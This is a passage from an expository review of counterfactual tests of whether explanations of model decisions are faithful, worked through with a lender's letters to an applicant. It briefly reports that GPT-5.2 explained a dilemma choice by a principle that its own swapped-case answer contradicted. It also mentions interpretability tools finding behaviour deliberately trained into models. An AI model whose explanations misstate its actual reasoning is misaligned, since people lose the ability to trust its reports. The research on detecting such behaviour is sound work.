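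Hase and Bansal added two controls that earlier experiments had lacked. They measured how accurately each person predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and they balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that people couldn't succeed by giving the correct answer. They tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, who made over 2,100 predictions of the model's outputs on film reviews and income data. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points. A method that compares each case with a similar known one raised accuracy on changed inputs by about 10 points. They found no other clear benefits, and the students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

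*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let people edit a model's inputs and watch its predictions change while they were learning about it. They were still only slightly better than guessing at predicting the model's outputs, and explanations did not improve their accuracy, even for simple linear models.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the test to explanations that language models write. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates it with a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for starfish too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right. This version of the test counts only the changed inputs for which the reader can infer an answer from the explanation.

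Mayne and colleagues restored the comparison with an observer who has no explanation, and introduced the normalised gain. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. They paired each question with a changed case, usually a real record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to the changed case, with and without seeing its explanation. The 7,000 pairs of cases came equally from seven datasets.

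The normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent correspond to gains of about 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent. The normalised gain averaged 43 percent on a diabetes dataset but only 6 percent on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made the predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

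A gain doesn't prove that an explanation describes the real process, because explanations from outside models worked nearly as well, as described in the opening section. Some of the gain may also come from correcting a bias in the observers. Without an explanation, they often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't. Explanations roughly halved this error for the three weaker observers, which gained 11 to 12 points overall, compared with about 5 for the two stronger ones. The gain also shrank as the changed cases became less similar to the original.

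Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a different kind of explanation, produced by three tools that describe a language model's internal activations. The tools had helped investigators find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but they did not help an observer predict how edits to ordinary prompts would change a model's responses. A tool's success in one setting may therefore be weak evidence that it will work in another.

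### Why a separate program is easier to test

Karvonen and colleagues had to run each prompt 30 times because a language model's responses vary. They counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. A rule engine needs only one run per changed case, and a credit model can usually score thousands of changed applications for less than it costs to write one letter. Because these decisions aren't random, a good enough explanation could in principle let an observer predict the decision in every case.

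Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to a model can run the changed case instead of predicting the result. This limits the uses of their prediction test, but it is very useful to a lender. Before the lender sends Nadia's letter, a program can find each sentence about what would have happened, make the change it describes and run the model. If a loan one tenth smaller still scores 0.50, the lender has to remove the sentence that said otherwise. This check needs no observer, so the lender can run it on every letter and keep the prediction test for choosing between narrators.

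Lukassen and colleagues used a similar arrangement to test narrations of energy forecasts. For each of 60 weeks, they changed the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, for instance by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by 25 percent, and ran the forecasting model again. Language models then predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. Giving them the narration did not significantly improve their accuracy. They did worst when the forecast stayed about the same, recognising at most a quarter of those cases.

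However, these observers had the SHAP values in both conditions, so the experiment measured what prose adds to the numbers. Most applicants never see the numbers. To find out what a letter conveys to them, a lender should compare it with no explanation and with a letter from a narrator that received only the application and the outcome. The difference between the two letters measures what the record contributed.

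An explanation can also be compared with a fixed template. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, identified the sentences in a passage that most influenced a language model's answer. Inserting the top sentence into a template improved an observer's predictions about other questions by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o mini turned the same kind of evidence into a fluent sentence, the improvement was only about 2 points, perhaps because the rewriting dropped details that the template quoted in full. The observer was a language model and the task was reading comprehension, so the gap could be smaller for a loan letter, but the result suggests that more fluent prose doesn't necessarily convey more.

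### Where the test fails

Changing one figure can create an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 26-year-old with thirty years in the same job. A predictive model will still return a score, but that score is weak evidence of how the model treats real people. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that a test's result can depend on how the input is altered. It tested whether the words an explanation marks as important preserve a language model's answer better than random words do. For one model and task, the marked words did better 86 percent of the time when the rest of the text was deleted, but only 43 percent of the time when the rest was replaced with words from other examples.

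*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes and a tolerance for error, and requires that the model's training covered such changes. A lender can come close to this by following Mayne and colleagues in choosing real applications that resemble Nadia's. Rule engines are less of a problem because they apply the same rules to impossible applicants as to real ones.

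Changing one feature, even by a realistic amount, can test the wrong thing when features tend to change together. The lender can test how much Nadia's time in her job mattered by changing it to twelve months and leaving everything else alone. But if she waits eight months, she will also have been with the bank for longer and may have paid off some debts. To test an explanation that advises her to wait, the lender needs to re-run the decision with all of these changed.

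When two suppliers are equally good, a trivial change to the file can move the order from one to the other, so the result is unpredictable even when the narration is faithful. A faithful narration will include the tie, and the test should then accept either supplier as a correct prediction.

Testing an old explanation against an updated component causes a different mistake. Suppose the council corrects its savings limit to 15,000 euros and then re-runs Ana's case to check her old letter. The new version no longer rejects her over her savings, so the letter looks unfaithful, although it accurately described the refusal she received. The council has to run the old version to check the reason for a past decision, and the current version to check a sentence about what will happen if Ana applies again.

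The prediction test is also unreliable if the observer already knows the subject. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026), language models predicted how another model would classify texts. The cases were balanced so that an observer who always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. On several datasets, observers who saw only the task and the category names, with no information about the other model, scored above 70 percent, so they must have shared at least 40 percent of its errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little. For one set of medical occupations, a sensible description of what the model associated with dentists ("teeth", "board-certified") led to the same score as an unhelpful one ("Professor", "Faculty").

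Replacing the category names with labels like "Class 1" stops observers from relying on general knowledge, but an explanation can then score well by revealing what the labels mean. One that only revealed which label meant "surgeon" scored higher than every real method. The observers were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters. Larger ones probably know more about the subjects, which could make the problem worse.

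A letter can therefore be perfectly faithful and produce no gain. Any loan officer knows that missed payments count against an applicant, so a letter that mentions them won't improve the officer's predictions. A better test uses cases in which the model behaves unexpectedly, such as the German applicants whose "critical" credit history helped them. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies this idea systematically to some of its data, keeping only changed cases where the observer and the model gave different answers. The resulting score measures performance on surprising cases, so a lender shouldn't quote it as the accuracy of a typical letter.

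### What full verification requires

To verify a narration fully, an organisation needs seven things:

| Requirement | Why it is necessary | What current studies do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved inputs and component version | A re-run with other data or software tests a different decision | Most experiments meet this, because researchers keep the data and the model fixed |
| A component that can be re-run | Without one, nobody can test statements about what would have happened | Lukassen and colleagues re-ran their forecasting model, and OptiChat solves the changed problem again |
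| The exact text shown | The narrator may write something different next time | Handschuh and colleagues store every answer |
| A test suited to each kind of statement | A record can confirm a score but not a prediction | Studies usually test one or two kinds |
| A measure of omission | A text can mislead although every sentence is true | Lera-Leri and colleagues count the reasons mentioned, and Van den Bulck and colleagues count the top features |
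| An error threshold and a fallback | Someone has to decide when a text is too unreliable to send | He and Martens revise flagged texts, but some still fail after nine revisions |
| Trials with real readers | People can misunderstand an accurate text | Xu and colleagues tested laypeople and physicians, but did not check whether the text was faithful to the classifier |

No published study seems to meet all seven requirements. The studies that check the text most carefully rarely involve readers, and few of the large experiments with readers check the text against the decision component. The first two requirements may be the hardest to meet outside the laboratory. For example, a phone company that buys its credit scores can't re-run the model that produced them, because someone else owns it.

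The fourth requirement means sorting the sentences in a letter by what could prove them wrong:

| Sentence in Nadia's letter | Test |
|---|---|
| "Your score was 0.51." | Compare it with the record |
| "The main reason was your time in your current job." | Compare it with the attributions, and repeat the calculation to see whether the order is stable |
| "We would have approved a loan one tenth smaller." | Run the model with the smaller loan |
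| "We set the limit at 0.50 to keep our losses low." | Find the document in which the lender gave this reason |
| "People who change jobs often are less reliable." | Delete it, because neither the record nor a re-run can show that the model relied on this theory |

Re-runs can also help measure omission, because a program can change each factor the letter leaves out and check whether the decision flips. If the score is 0.95, perhaps none of these changes will flip the decision. If it is 0.51, almost any of them could, so the most serious omission would be how close Nadia came to a different decision.

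The error threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake can do. A wrong rank may be tolerable in one letter out of fifty, but false advice about how to get a loan should be much rarer. The lender also needs a sample large enough to estimate its error rate. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen letters, the lender can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its letters contain a mistake the reviewers would recognise. If the rate is too high, the lender can go back to the fixed template.

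Language models are a poor substitute for people in the final trials. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the same explanations improved accuracy by about 15 points when the observer was a stronger language model and by about 30 when it was a weaker one. Because the gain depends heavily on the reader, a lender that tested its letters only on language models could easily misjudge how much applicants learn from them. The lender could instead show volunteers a letter like Nadia's, ask which of several changes would have led to an approval, and run the decision model to check their answers.
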